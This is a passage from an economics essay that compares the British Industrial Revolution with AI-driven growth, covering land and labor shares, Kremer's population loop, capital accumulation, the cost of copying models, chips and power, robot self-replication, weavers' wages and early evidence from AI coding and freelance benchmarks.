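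British income growth rose by 0.95 percentage points in Clancy's figures, so the escape from land accounts for between a quarter and a half of the rise. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the estimate mixes periods and sources. Without the escape, growth would still have risen roughly seven- to elevenfold from its medieval rate.

A modern economy has almost nothing to gain in this way. Land and natural resources account for less than 5% of income, so population growth of 1% a year slows growth in income per person by at most 0.05 percentage points.

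The effect looks larger in the table's last row because that row is based on wages, which rose partly at the expense of landowners. If land had kept its old importance, productivity would have had to grow 16% a decade to explain the same wage data. But labor's weight in production rose from 0.23 to 0.36, which would have raised wages by more than half over the century even if output per worker had stayed the same.

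Land's declining importance also allowed wages to keep rising for longer. In the old economy, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually have raised wages fourfold before population growth stopped the rise. With land's importance at its 1860 level, the same productivity growth could have raised them 18-fold. Bouscasse and colleagues think this explains why earlier golden ages, such as those in Song China and Holland, could make people much richer for centuries without leading to permanent growth.

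The same model offers a new explanation of Engels' Pause, when English wages stagnated despite rising productivity. Friedrich Engels argued that capitalists had taken the gains, and people now cite the period in debates about whether automation will hold wages down. In the model, rapid population growth is enough to explain the stagnation. If that is right, the pause is a poor precedent for AI in countries whose populations hardly grow.

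### The loop from people to ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the same shortage of land but tracks population instead of incomes. In the earlier example, productivity growth of 0.3% a year supported population growth of 1% a year. In Kremer's theory, which Garfinkel tested, the extra people also speed up invention, because inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it.

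Suppose productivity growth is proportional to the population. Once the population has doubled, productivity grows by 0.6% a year and the population by 2%. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the one after that about 12. Income per person doesn't change, but the economy as a whole grows faster and faster.

Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500 the larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. If size made no difference, the four regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in technology in the same order as in land area. This is better evidence than the ancient population figures that Garfinkel criticized, because it needs only a ranking. But four regions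 are very few, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could farm.

There are other reasons to think the loop was weak. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that Kremer's model probably gives too much credit to invention, because farmers also raised output by clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals. Population responded weakly to income in England, where Bouscasse and colleagues find that a doubling of income raised population growth by only three to six percentage points per decade. Their data can't rule out Kremer's theory, though, because his population figures imply productivity growth of only about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is too small to tell apart from zero.

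In Kremer's account, the loop ended because population can grow only so fast. Once technology improved faster than that, incomes rose. Parents with higher incomes had fewer children, partly because their time was worth more and education mattered more, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. World population growth reached 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same theory to explain why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. The theory also predicts that output can't grow much faster than the population for long. They point out that the fastest long-term growth on record is around 3% a year, close to the highest rates of population growth.

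AI could restart the loop if output paid for more AI workers and those workers produced both goods and ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu model when growth would accelerate if society could accumulate labor this way. The number of workers would also respond to output much more strongly and quickly than in the old loop. In England, doubling income raised annual population growth by at most 0.6 percentage points. If society spent a constant share of its output on AI workers, doubling output would pay for twice as many new ones each year, and they wouldn't need years to grow up. They also wouldn't need farmland for food, so people could keep more of the gains.

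If Kremer is right, the steady growth of the last 150 years is a poor guide to an economy with AI workers, because the loop was broken for most of that time. This makes faster growth more plausible, even though an economy can't escape its dependence on land a second time. But it requires AI that can do the work of inventors, not just clerks and programmers.

### Scarce land then, scarce labor now

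Between 1600 and 1800, English towns and workshops grew, but they still depended on fields and forests for food and much of their fuel. Coal and steam then let producers expand despite the shortage of land. Computing has grown similarly since the 1970s, but it still depends on people to write and use software. If AI lets producers expand despite the shortage of people, growth could jump again.

The parallel is appealing because it identifies a cause, the replacement of the scarcest input. It also predicts that labor will become less important as AI spreads, just as land did.

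Labor would be much harder to replace, however, because people do thousands of different jobs. Coal replaced land in one of its main uses, supplying energy, and that was enough to cut land's weight in production almost by half. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay goes to cognitive work, so AI would have to take over all of that work to reduce labor's role by a comparable amount. Even then, labor's share of income would probably fall by less than half, because people would spend more on the work that still needed a human. Britain's escape from its dependence on land was also incomplete. It needed land to grow wheat, and land still had a weight of 0.29 in 1860.

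Labor's share of income is the obvious place to look for signs of a similar escape. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% of output in American business outside farming in the third quarter of 2026. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. (Other measures give higher levels, such as the 60% or so in Anthropic's scenarios, so changes mean more than the level itself.)

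Most of the decline came before AI was in wide use. The share was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, and still 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. The annual changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) imply that it had fallen to about 54.5% by the third quarter of 2024. It has fallen another one and a half percentage points since then.

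The latest fall, about 0.9 points in a year, is roughly twice the average pace since 2000. AI may be contributing, but a single year is weak evidence because the figures can be revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%, then raised it. Its next revision, covering the third quarter, is due on December 8.

Labor's share has fallen by about 0.7% of its level per year since 2000, slightly faster than land's weight fell in Britain between 1760 and 1860. Yet American growth has not taken off. Output per hour has risen by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

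One reason may be that labor's share of income can fall without machines replacing anyone. The news site GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalization. Employers who gain bargaining power can pay out a smaller part of output in wages even if they need just as many workers. The share could also stay high while AI advanced quickly, if the remaining human work became more expensive. The share is therefore a poor early warning on its own.

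The British data suggest a stricter test. Land rents in Britain rose only modestly while the numbers of workers and machines grew very fast. By analogy, if AI were freeing the economy from its need for labor, pay would lag while output soared. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay in American business outside farming rose by 1.0%, less than the 2.1% rise in output per hour, but total output rose by only 2.3%. So far, American workers seem to be receiving a smaller share of ordinary growth.

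### What else a rich economy starts with

Britain had other shortages besides land. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel lists several features of pre-industrial economies. Most people were poor, uneducated and unfree, and many modern financial and legal institutions did not exist. Goods and news traveled no faster than the wind or a horse. Organized research played almost no part in growth. Rich countries overcame these obstacles long ago, so they can take up a new technology faster than Britain could. But removing such obstacles may be part of the reason British growth rose so much, and rich countries have less to gain from doing so.

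Rich countries today also have far more capital than Britain had when it began to industrialize. Crafts estimates that Britain's capital stock grew by 0.7% a year between 1760 and 1780, a rate at which it would take a century to double. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the American capital stock is roughly $400,000 per worker. A country that rich can invest several percent of its output in a new technology without causing hunger.

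A large research workforce helps a country develop and use AI, but it also raises the amount of extra research needed to speed up growth. A hundred more skilled mechanics could noticeably speed up invention when few people worked on machines, whereas a hundred more researchers would hardly matter now. To raise growth much, AI therefore has to add research effort on the scale of the existing workforce.

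More of the economy is also sheltered from competition today. Government, nonprofit organizations and households produced about 23% of American GDP in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A cheaper mill could put hand spinners out of work within a few years, but a cheaper rival can't force a public school to automate its teaching. Licensing rules also protect some private services, including much of medicine and law. These parts of the economy would adopt AI only if they chose to.

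A new technology adds less to growth if it replaces an older source of growth that is fading. That may be why American growth stayed at about 2% through electricity, cars and computers, as Halperin's chart shows. AI could then be as important as electricity and still only keep growth at 2%. Britain had little growth to replace in 1760, so nearly everything the machines added raised its growth rate.

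## Copying software and building factories, chips and power plants

Someone had to build every machine that raised Britain's growth rate. A mill owner who wanted twice as much yarn needed another set of spinning frames, more power to drive them and more people to tend them. A company can duplicate an AI model by copying a file. But the copy needs a chip to run on, and people still have to make the chip, build the data center that houses it and connect the data center to a power supply.

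### How quickly Britain built up its capital

The economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that Britain invested about 9% of its national income in the 1760s and almost 14% in the 1850s. The increase sounds small, but it made a large difference because part of all investment only replaces what has worn out:

growth of capital = (share of output invested ÷ capital-output ratio) − wear

The capital-output ratio is the value of all capital divided by a year's output. If the ratio were 3 and 2.3% of capital wore out each year, investing 9% of output would make capital grow by 0.7% a year, and investing 14% would make it grow by about 2.4%.

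Crafts's figures show a similar rise in the growth rate of Britain's capital, from 0.7% a year in 1760–1780 to 3% in 1830–1856. Even at the later rate, capital took 23 years to double. His figures imply that Britain had about four and a half times as much capital in 1850 as in 1760.

These estimates are approximate. Feinstein begins *Capital Formation in Great Britain* (2008) by defining conjecture as "an opinion formed on slight or defective evidence or none", and says that this describes many of his results very well. The evidence on manufacturing was especially poor. But even if his estimates were off by two or three percentage points of national income, British capital would still have taken decades to double.

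The cotton industry expanded much faster. Its use of raw cotton grew by about 5.6% a year between 1750 and 1850, doubling roughly every 13 years. This is a rough guide to the number of spindles, because later machines also spun faster. Cotton could grow so quickly because it started small and drew workers, iron and savings from the rest of the economy, which the country as a whole could not do. The same caution applies to AI, because its most impressive growth figures describe chips and data centers, which are still a small part of the economy.

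### Paying for training once

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, which can keep many thousands of chips busy for months. The finished weights fit in a file. Those of Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, take up about 500 gigabytes, less than many laptops can store. The cost of each copy is then

cost per copy = (training cost ÷ number of copies) + cost of running one copy

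If training costs $1 billion and the developer runs a thousand copies, the training cost is $1 million per copy. With a million copies, it is $1,000 per copy. The cost of running each copy doesn't fall in this way, because every additional copy needs its own share of a chip.

People could copy inventions during the Industrial Revolution too, as the smuggled blueprints showed, but somebody still had to build each machine, and every new mechanic and spinner had to learn the trade from the beginning. A developer that teaches a model a new skill can give that skill to every copy with one update. Mistakes spread in the same way, so a fault that would affect one badly trained worker can affect millions of copies at once.

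The chips that train a model can then run copies of it, whereas the tools that made a steam engine couldn't pump water out of a mine. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which each of these chips ran 57.5 agents at once, where an agent is one session of a model working through a task by itself. At that rate, the developer could run 5.75 million copies as soon as training ended. Each copy can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so together they would work as many hours as about 24 million employees.

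The number of copies each chip can run varies widely, however. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per second with Kimi K2.6, depending on how much material the model had to process at once. If each copy produces 35 tokens a second, each chip could run between 4 and 170 copies.

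The most capable models need more hardware. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the same chips could run 11 to 57 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model, as with the best models. If the benchmark reported by Wccftech used a similarly efficient model, one chip would run one to five copies of a top model. The table applies these estimates to the 100,000 chips.

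| Basis of the estimate | Copies per chip | Copies on 100,000 chips | Full-time employees working the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6, short requests | 170 | 17 million | 71 million |
| Wccftech's benchmark | 57.5 | 5.75 million | 24 million |
| Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6, very long requests | 4 | 420,000 | 1.8 million |
| Li and Bye, most capable models | 1–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 420,000–2.1 million |

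Even at the lowest figure, one company's training hardware provides as many working hours as a city's workforce, but hours are a poor measure of useful work. *Our latest work* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Until models meet that standard, a developer who makes a million copies of one gets assistants that each need some supervision.

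### Chips, data centers and electricity

Li and Bye estimate that the chips manufactured from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The main limit on chip production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to hold a model's weights. Li and Bye warn that slow data-center construction could delay the use of finished chips.

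AI hardware is still growing far faster than anything in industrial Britain. Luke Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales have grown more slowly since 2024, with the computing power sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year. If sales continue at that pace, growth in the installed total will eventually slow to the same rate. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) mentions some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

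These rates exaggerate how quickly companies are building, because they measure computing power and each new chip provides more of it. Between the second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 65% more chips but twice as much computing power. The capacity to run agents is growing faster still, rising 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

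Spending is a better match for the British investment figures. Data-center spending rose 57% in 2025, and analysts at Dell'Oro expected it to pass $1 trillion in 2026, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the five largest cloud companies spent $1.1 trillion on capital investments in the past five years, and that analysts expect another $5.3 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is about 3.4% of American GDP in 2024, though some of this spending is on data centers in other countries.

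Spending can't grow at 57% a year for long, because it would exceed American GDP in under eight years unless GDP also grew much faster. Money may run short well before that. Epoch AI compared the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle earn from their operations with their spending on buildings and equipment. If that spending stays on its trend, it will use up all their operating cash, and further growth will depend on lenders and shareholders.

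Demand doesn't seem to be the problem yet. Epoch AI puts growth in the capacity to run models at 3.4-fold a year and growth in the number of tokens that people use at about tenfold. The second figure comes from rough proxies such as Google's own traffic, and much of the growth may involve small, cheap models. If the gap is real, the price of using the largest models will rise, and companies will keep them for the most valuable work. (A shortage of compute could also slow AI research.)

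Each AI agent needs little electricity, but the many chips in use need a lot in total. Wccftech gives 61,400 agents per megawatt, or about 16 watts each, compared with about 100 watts for a human body. The best models would need perhaps 200 to 900 watts per agent if their power use rises in proportion to the extra hardware they need. The chips in use in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

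A new power plant or grid connection can take several years, and a delay sets a developer back further when everything else is growing quickly. If a developer's computing capacity would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, a one-year wait for power leaves it with less than a third of the capacity it had planned, and a two-year wait leaves it with about an eleventh. A British mill owner who waited two years for an engine fell only slightly behind, because the country's capital grew by at most 6% in that time. More efficient chips let a developer do more with the power it already has. According to Wccftech, a GB300 system runs over 20 times as many agents per megawatt as one built with Nvidia's older H200.

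### The falling price of AI

Better chips and software together quickly lower the cost of a given level of AI performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question, and within 18 months it cost 0.04 cents.

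By Roodman and Bye's measure, the price of AI is falling 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973, and six times as fast as the price of computing. Cheaper chips therefore explain only a small part of the decline, and most of it must come from better software, smaller models and thinner profit margins. Better software is the part developers can copy, so an improvement immediately makes existing chips more useful as well as new ones.

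How fast prices fall depends on what one measures. The rate ranges from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found declines of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

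One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies lose money, so prices may be falling partly because investors subsidize customers. But a constant subsidy wouldn't affect the rate of decline. Even if companies charged the full cost three years ago and charge only a tenth of it now, the true cost would still have fallen about sixfold a year.

Another reader pointed out that the 13-fold figure also leaves out failed attempts and the cost of checking, which Frey calls the verification tax. If a task uses $1 of AI and $20 of an expert's time, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total cost from $21 to about $20.08. Companies will gain much more where a computer can check the work. The 13-fold figure is good evidence that digital workers could become cheap soon after they become possible, but it is little help in predicting when they will become possible.

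### Robots that build robots

Nobody can copy a robot for free. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* considers how fast physical production could grow once AI can direct it. Forethought, a research group, expects this to start later than rapid progress in software and to go more slowly at first, because robots take longer to build and data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. It describes three stages:

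1. AI directs human workers, for instance by watching them through cameras and giving them advice as they work.
2. Robots replace the workers, including those who build robots and factories.
3. Very small machines build things at an atomic scale.

Forethought guesses that the first stage could increase physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double if people who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work.

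This stage needs no new robots, so it could make physical output grow much faster than in industrial Britain. But a tenfold gain looks too high. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, would produce only about 2.6 times as much with the same machines and buildings, if labor has the weight of 0.7 that Erdil and Besiroglu use. The best firms tend to have better equipment too, and Forethought admits that AI advice would improve equipment less. People would also have to accept constant monitoring. Still, even a 2.5-fold gain over a decade would mean growth of nearly 10% a year, so a slow start in robotics wouldn't rule out a fast transition.

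The second stage could last longer because robots and factories would produce more robots and factories. Forethought thinks their number could initially double in about a year, using today's physical technology, but its appendix is less definite and ends with an estimate of "a few years". By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

One of the two methods behind Forethought's estimate compares the value of American factories with what they produce. In 2022, manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought prints billions, evidently by mistake). If factories made only more factories and equipment, they would reproduce their own value in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to make this two to four times faster, and round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labor.

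The other calculation is of how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But new factories take one or two years to build, and using them for only a few months before the next doubling would be very expensive. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to one or two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the office work that goes into making robots.

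The first method leaves out mines, power stations, ports and roads, which would also have to grow. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply a capital-output ratio of 3.5 for the whole American economy, compared with about 2.1 for manufacturing. The doubling time also depends on how much of their output people are willing to reinvest. The table uses the same formula as for Britain, without allowing for wear.

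| Share of output reinvested | Doubling time, manufacturing alone | Doubling time, whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 14%, as in Britain in the 1850s | 11 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 3.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 100% | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |

At the British investment rate, a modern economy would double its capital in 18 years, not much less than the 23 years Britain took. Most of the difference between industrial speeds and Forethought's estimate therefore comes from reinvesting almost everything. Britain couldn't reinvest that much because its workers had to eat, but an economy of robots might come close.

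Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. If robot makers learn as quickly as the whole economy has, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots. Starting from one doubling a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow about 500-fold in a little over five years. As an upper limit, Forethought points to fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. But flies and rats find their food ready-made, while robot factories would need refined metals, chips and motors.

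### Materials, energy and construction time

Forethought responds to worries about materials by arguing that shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. That is true, but output took decades to double in the past. A mining company that can double production in 20 years may not be able to do it in one. Machines with our physical abilities could in principle be made of carbon, oxygen and other common elements, as the human body is, but today's engineers can't build them.

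The total energy available is a distant limit on the number of robots. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots if they were as efficient as people. Building enough power plants is the nearer problem, because each doubling of the robots would require roughly doubling their electricity supply.

Construction time is the hardest of these problems to avoid, because a factory that takes a year to build can't contribute to doublings that happen within that year. Forethought notes that people have built very ambitious factories in less than a year when they tried hard. It also cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers have doubled about every two years. But like British cotton, these industries started small and relied on suppliers that were growing much more slowly. Robots could grow this way at first by taking over existing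 factories. Once they had taken over all of those, they would have to build everything else they needed as well.

### How much faster than Britain

Software is easy to copy, which makes a much faster transition than Britain's more likely for work done on a computer. Shortages of chips and power can slow this transition, but computing capacity doubles in months, and better software raises the output of existing chips. Physical work will probably change at closer to the pace of the Industrial Revolution until robots can build robots, unless AI turns out to be very good at directing human workers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts the same difference within science, with physical research and development advancing less than digital work by the end of the decade.

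Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made. Reaching 100 million would take ten doublings. That would take ten years if the number doubled every year, or about five and a half if robots get cheaper as fast as Forethought expects. The number of robots of all kinds in the world last took six years to double, and at that rate ten doublings would take sixty years.

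## Whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive

Industrial machines replaced workers, though people often say that they made workers more productive and that AI, by contrast, will replace them. Spinning machines took over most of hand spinners' work, and power looms later did the same to hand weavers. Britain kept growing because people who lost one kind of work could move to another that machines couldn't yet do.

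### Spinners and weavers

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's mule, which spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how many former spinners took up weaving, because it was easy to learn and cheap to start at home. The yarn still had to be woven, and almost all weavers worked on handlooms until at least 1806. By some accounts, a weaver earned 40 shillings for a four-day week in the best years, from about 1780 to 1800.

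Many economists of the time concluded that new machinery would always be this painless. David Ricardo, the most famous of them, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, although the weavers were already struggling by then.

| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly wage, in old pence | 240 | 99 |
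| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly wage, in old pence | 121 | 124 |
| Average wage of both groups, in old pence | 200 | 108 |

Adjusted for prices, weavers' pay more than halved in 14 years. Acemoglu and Johnson mostly blame the power loom, but the timing doesn't fit very well. About 85% of the fall in weavers' wages between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. The most a power loom could do in the mid-1820s was the work of seven and a half handlooms, and earlier models were slower. Even at that later speed, the looms of 1820 would have replaced about 106,000 hand weavers, fewer than half of those at work.

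Crowding probably caused much of the early fall in weavers' pay. Anyone could take up hand weaving, which had absorbed the spinners, and the number of weavers kept rising while pay per piece dropped. The power loom then made recovery impossible. By 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms, which at mid-1820s speeds could weave about three times as much as all the remaining hand weavers.

Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in 1821 and added a chapter on it to his *Principles of Political Economy*. In a letter that June, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labor did, there would be no demand for labor, though no machine of his time came close to doing that.

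### Wages and new tasks

Workers outside cotton didn't gain much at first either. Measured with the economic historian Robert Allen's price index, which Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, average real wages hardly rose in the early 1800s and did not clearly improve until well into the 1830s. But estimates vary, and Acemoglu and Johnson list four for the rise between 1770 and 1833: 8%, 13%, 21% and 40%. Crafts's figures imply that output per worker rose by roughly 30% over the same years, so pay lagged behind output on all but the highest estimate, which uses Gregory Clark's wages and prices.

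Acemoglu and Johnson explain the lag in wages by distinguishing average productivity from marginal productivity, the output one more worker adds. Suppose ten people pack 1,000 boxes a day by hand, and then a machine packs 3,000 a day with two people watching it. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 1,500, but a third person would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or raise wages. British workers also had little power to demand a share of the gains, since fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832 and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the wage stagnation to rapid population growth.

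Pay later rose with output. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of this rise to new tasks, which became widespread only after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry needed people to design, repair and maintain equipment, and larger firms needed clerks. American manufacturers standardized parts and procedures so that unskilled people could do technical work, and British firms copied their methods. A new task raises the demand for labor if only people can do it. But British workers also gained votes and stronger unions in the same decades, and Acemoglu and Johnson don't measure how much each change contributed to higher wages.

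### Why growth depended on displaced workers

Workers' moves from one trade to another affected output as well as wages. Suppose that one weaver needs six spinners, about the middle of the range for the early eighteenth century, and that the seven of them make one length of cloth a day. Spinning then becomes 167 times as productive, as it did between the early 1700s and 1795. If the six spinners stop working, output stays at one length a day. If they learn to weave and share the remaining spinning, the seven people make about 6.8 lengths.

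Almost all of the gain comes from the people the machine displaced moving to other work. This case is extreme because no amount of extra yarn can make up for a missing weaver, but a milder version of the effect occurs wherever essential tasks are hard to replace. The same effect explains why the gain from free software in the weak-link arithmetic roughly doubled once programmers could move to other work.

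AI would differ from the machines of the Industrial Revolution if it could also do the new tasks it creates. If the spinning machine could also have woven cloth as soon as cloth was in short supply, the spinners would have had no trade to move to. Production wouldn't have depended on them either, because the owner could have built more machines for whichever task was holding it up. With AI like this, growth could be much faster than it was in Britain, but a person could earn no more for a task than it would cost to have a machine do it.

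The speed of AI progress matters even if AI never learns to do everything. Displaced British spinners had about 20 good years as weavers. If AI takes two years to learn the task that displaced workers have just trained for, many of them will never earn back the cost of training. The worst case for growth is AI that is good enough to discourage people from learning a trade but not good enough to practice it alone. Skilled people would then become scarce just as their work became the bottleneck.

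### Young workers since 2022

If AI were already making it harder to enter the workforce, young people would probably notice first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) look for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, an American payroll company. They follow a fixed set of firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

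They find no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group of occupations, it grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

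The number of missing jobs is still small. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of these young workers in 2022, and this age group makes up less than 10% of the sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would account for a shortfall of at most about 1.2% of all jobs in these firms.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This is some evidence that replacing workers and assisting them have different effects, as they did for spinners and weavers.

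Handloom weavers became more numerous as their pay halved, because a weaver could always accept less for a piece of cloth. The young Americans lost jobs instead. A graduate can't usually get an office job by offering to work for half the salary, and so far Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found an adjustment in employment but not in base pay. AI's effects on office work may therefore appear late in average wages.

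The study doesn't show that AI caused the gap. In a simple comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points, and in a second sample of firms it cuts a 19-point difference to 6. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. But AI may affect graduates most because of what they learned at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

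Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Those findings strengthen the evidence for the pattern but not for AI as its cause, since ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022.

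### More code and more checking

Programmers hand over more of their work to AI than most people do, so their employers have already run into the bottlenecks that follow. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

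The company reached its goal in the tenth month. It recorded 44 pull requests per active developer in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. Not all of this increase came from AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, with colleagues' output in the same months as a baseline. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods give estimates of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the gain remains uncertain.

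The extra code needed more review. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Unlike a power loom, AI could therefore take on much of the new work it had created.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so the code didn't suddenly get worse. But this test misses flaws nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

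AI also did not reduce the number of people writing code at the company. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per developer roughly doubled, so about 50% more people were contributing. Some of the new contributors may have been managers who had written little code before, since managers gained most from AI. The company was an unusually favorable case because it put no limit on spending on AI tools, but it still saw little gain in its older code.

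The gains shrink further between writing software and delivering it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of AI tools up to and including agents that work on their own.

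| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work between the two, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and that human work at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. The estimate is evidence of weak links in actual production, but they infer it from the same shrinking gains, so it describes the pattern without independently confirming their explanation. Another possible explanation is that a lot of the code, which increased seventeenfold, was not needed.

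Demirer and colleagues then looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and even faster AI coding would solve neither problem.

### Complete paid projects

A system that writes code does part of a job. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how often AI can deliver everything a client pays for. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. Half of them took a person more than 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

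When the index began, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. Anthropic has released stronger models since then. At 15.8%, a client would still have rejected Fable 5's work on about five out of six projects. The index leaves out physical work and work that involves talking to the client, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could run a freelancer's business.

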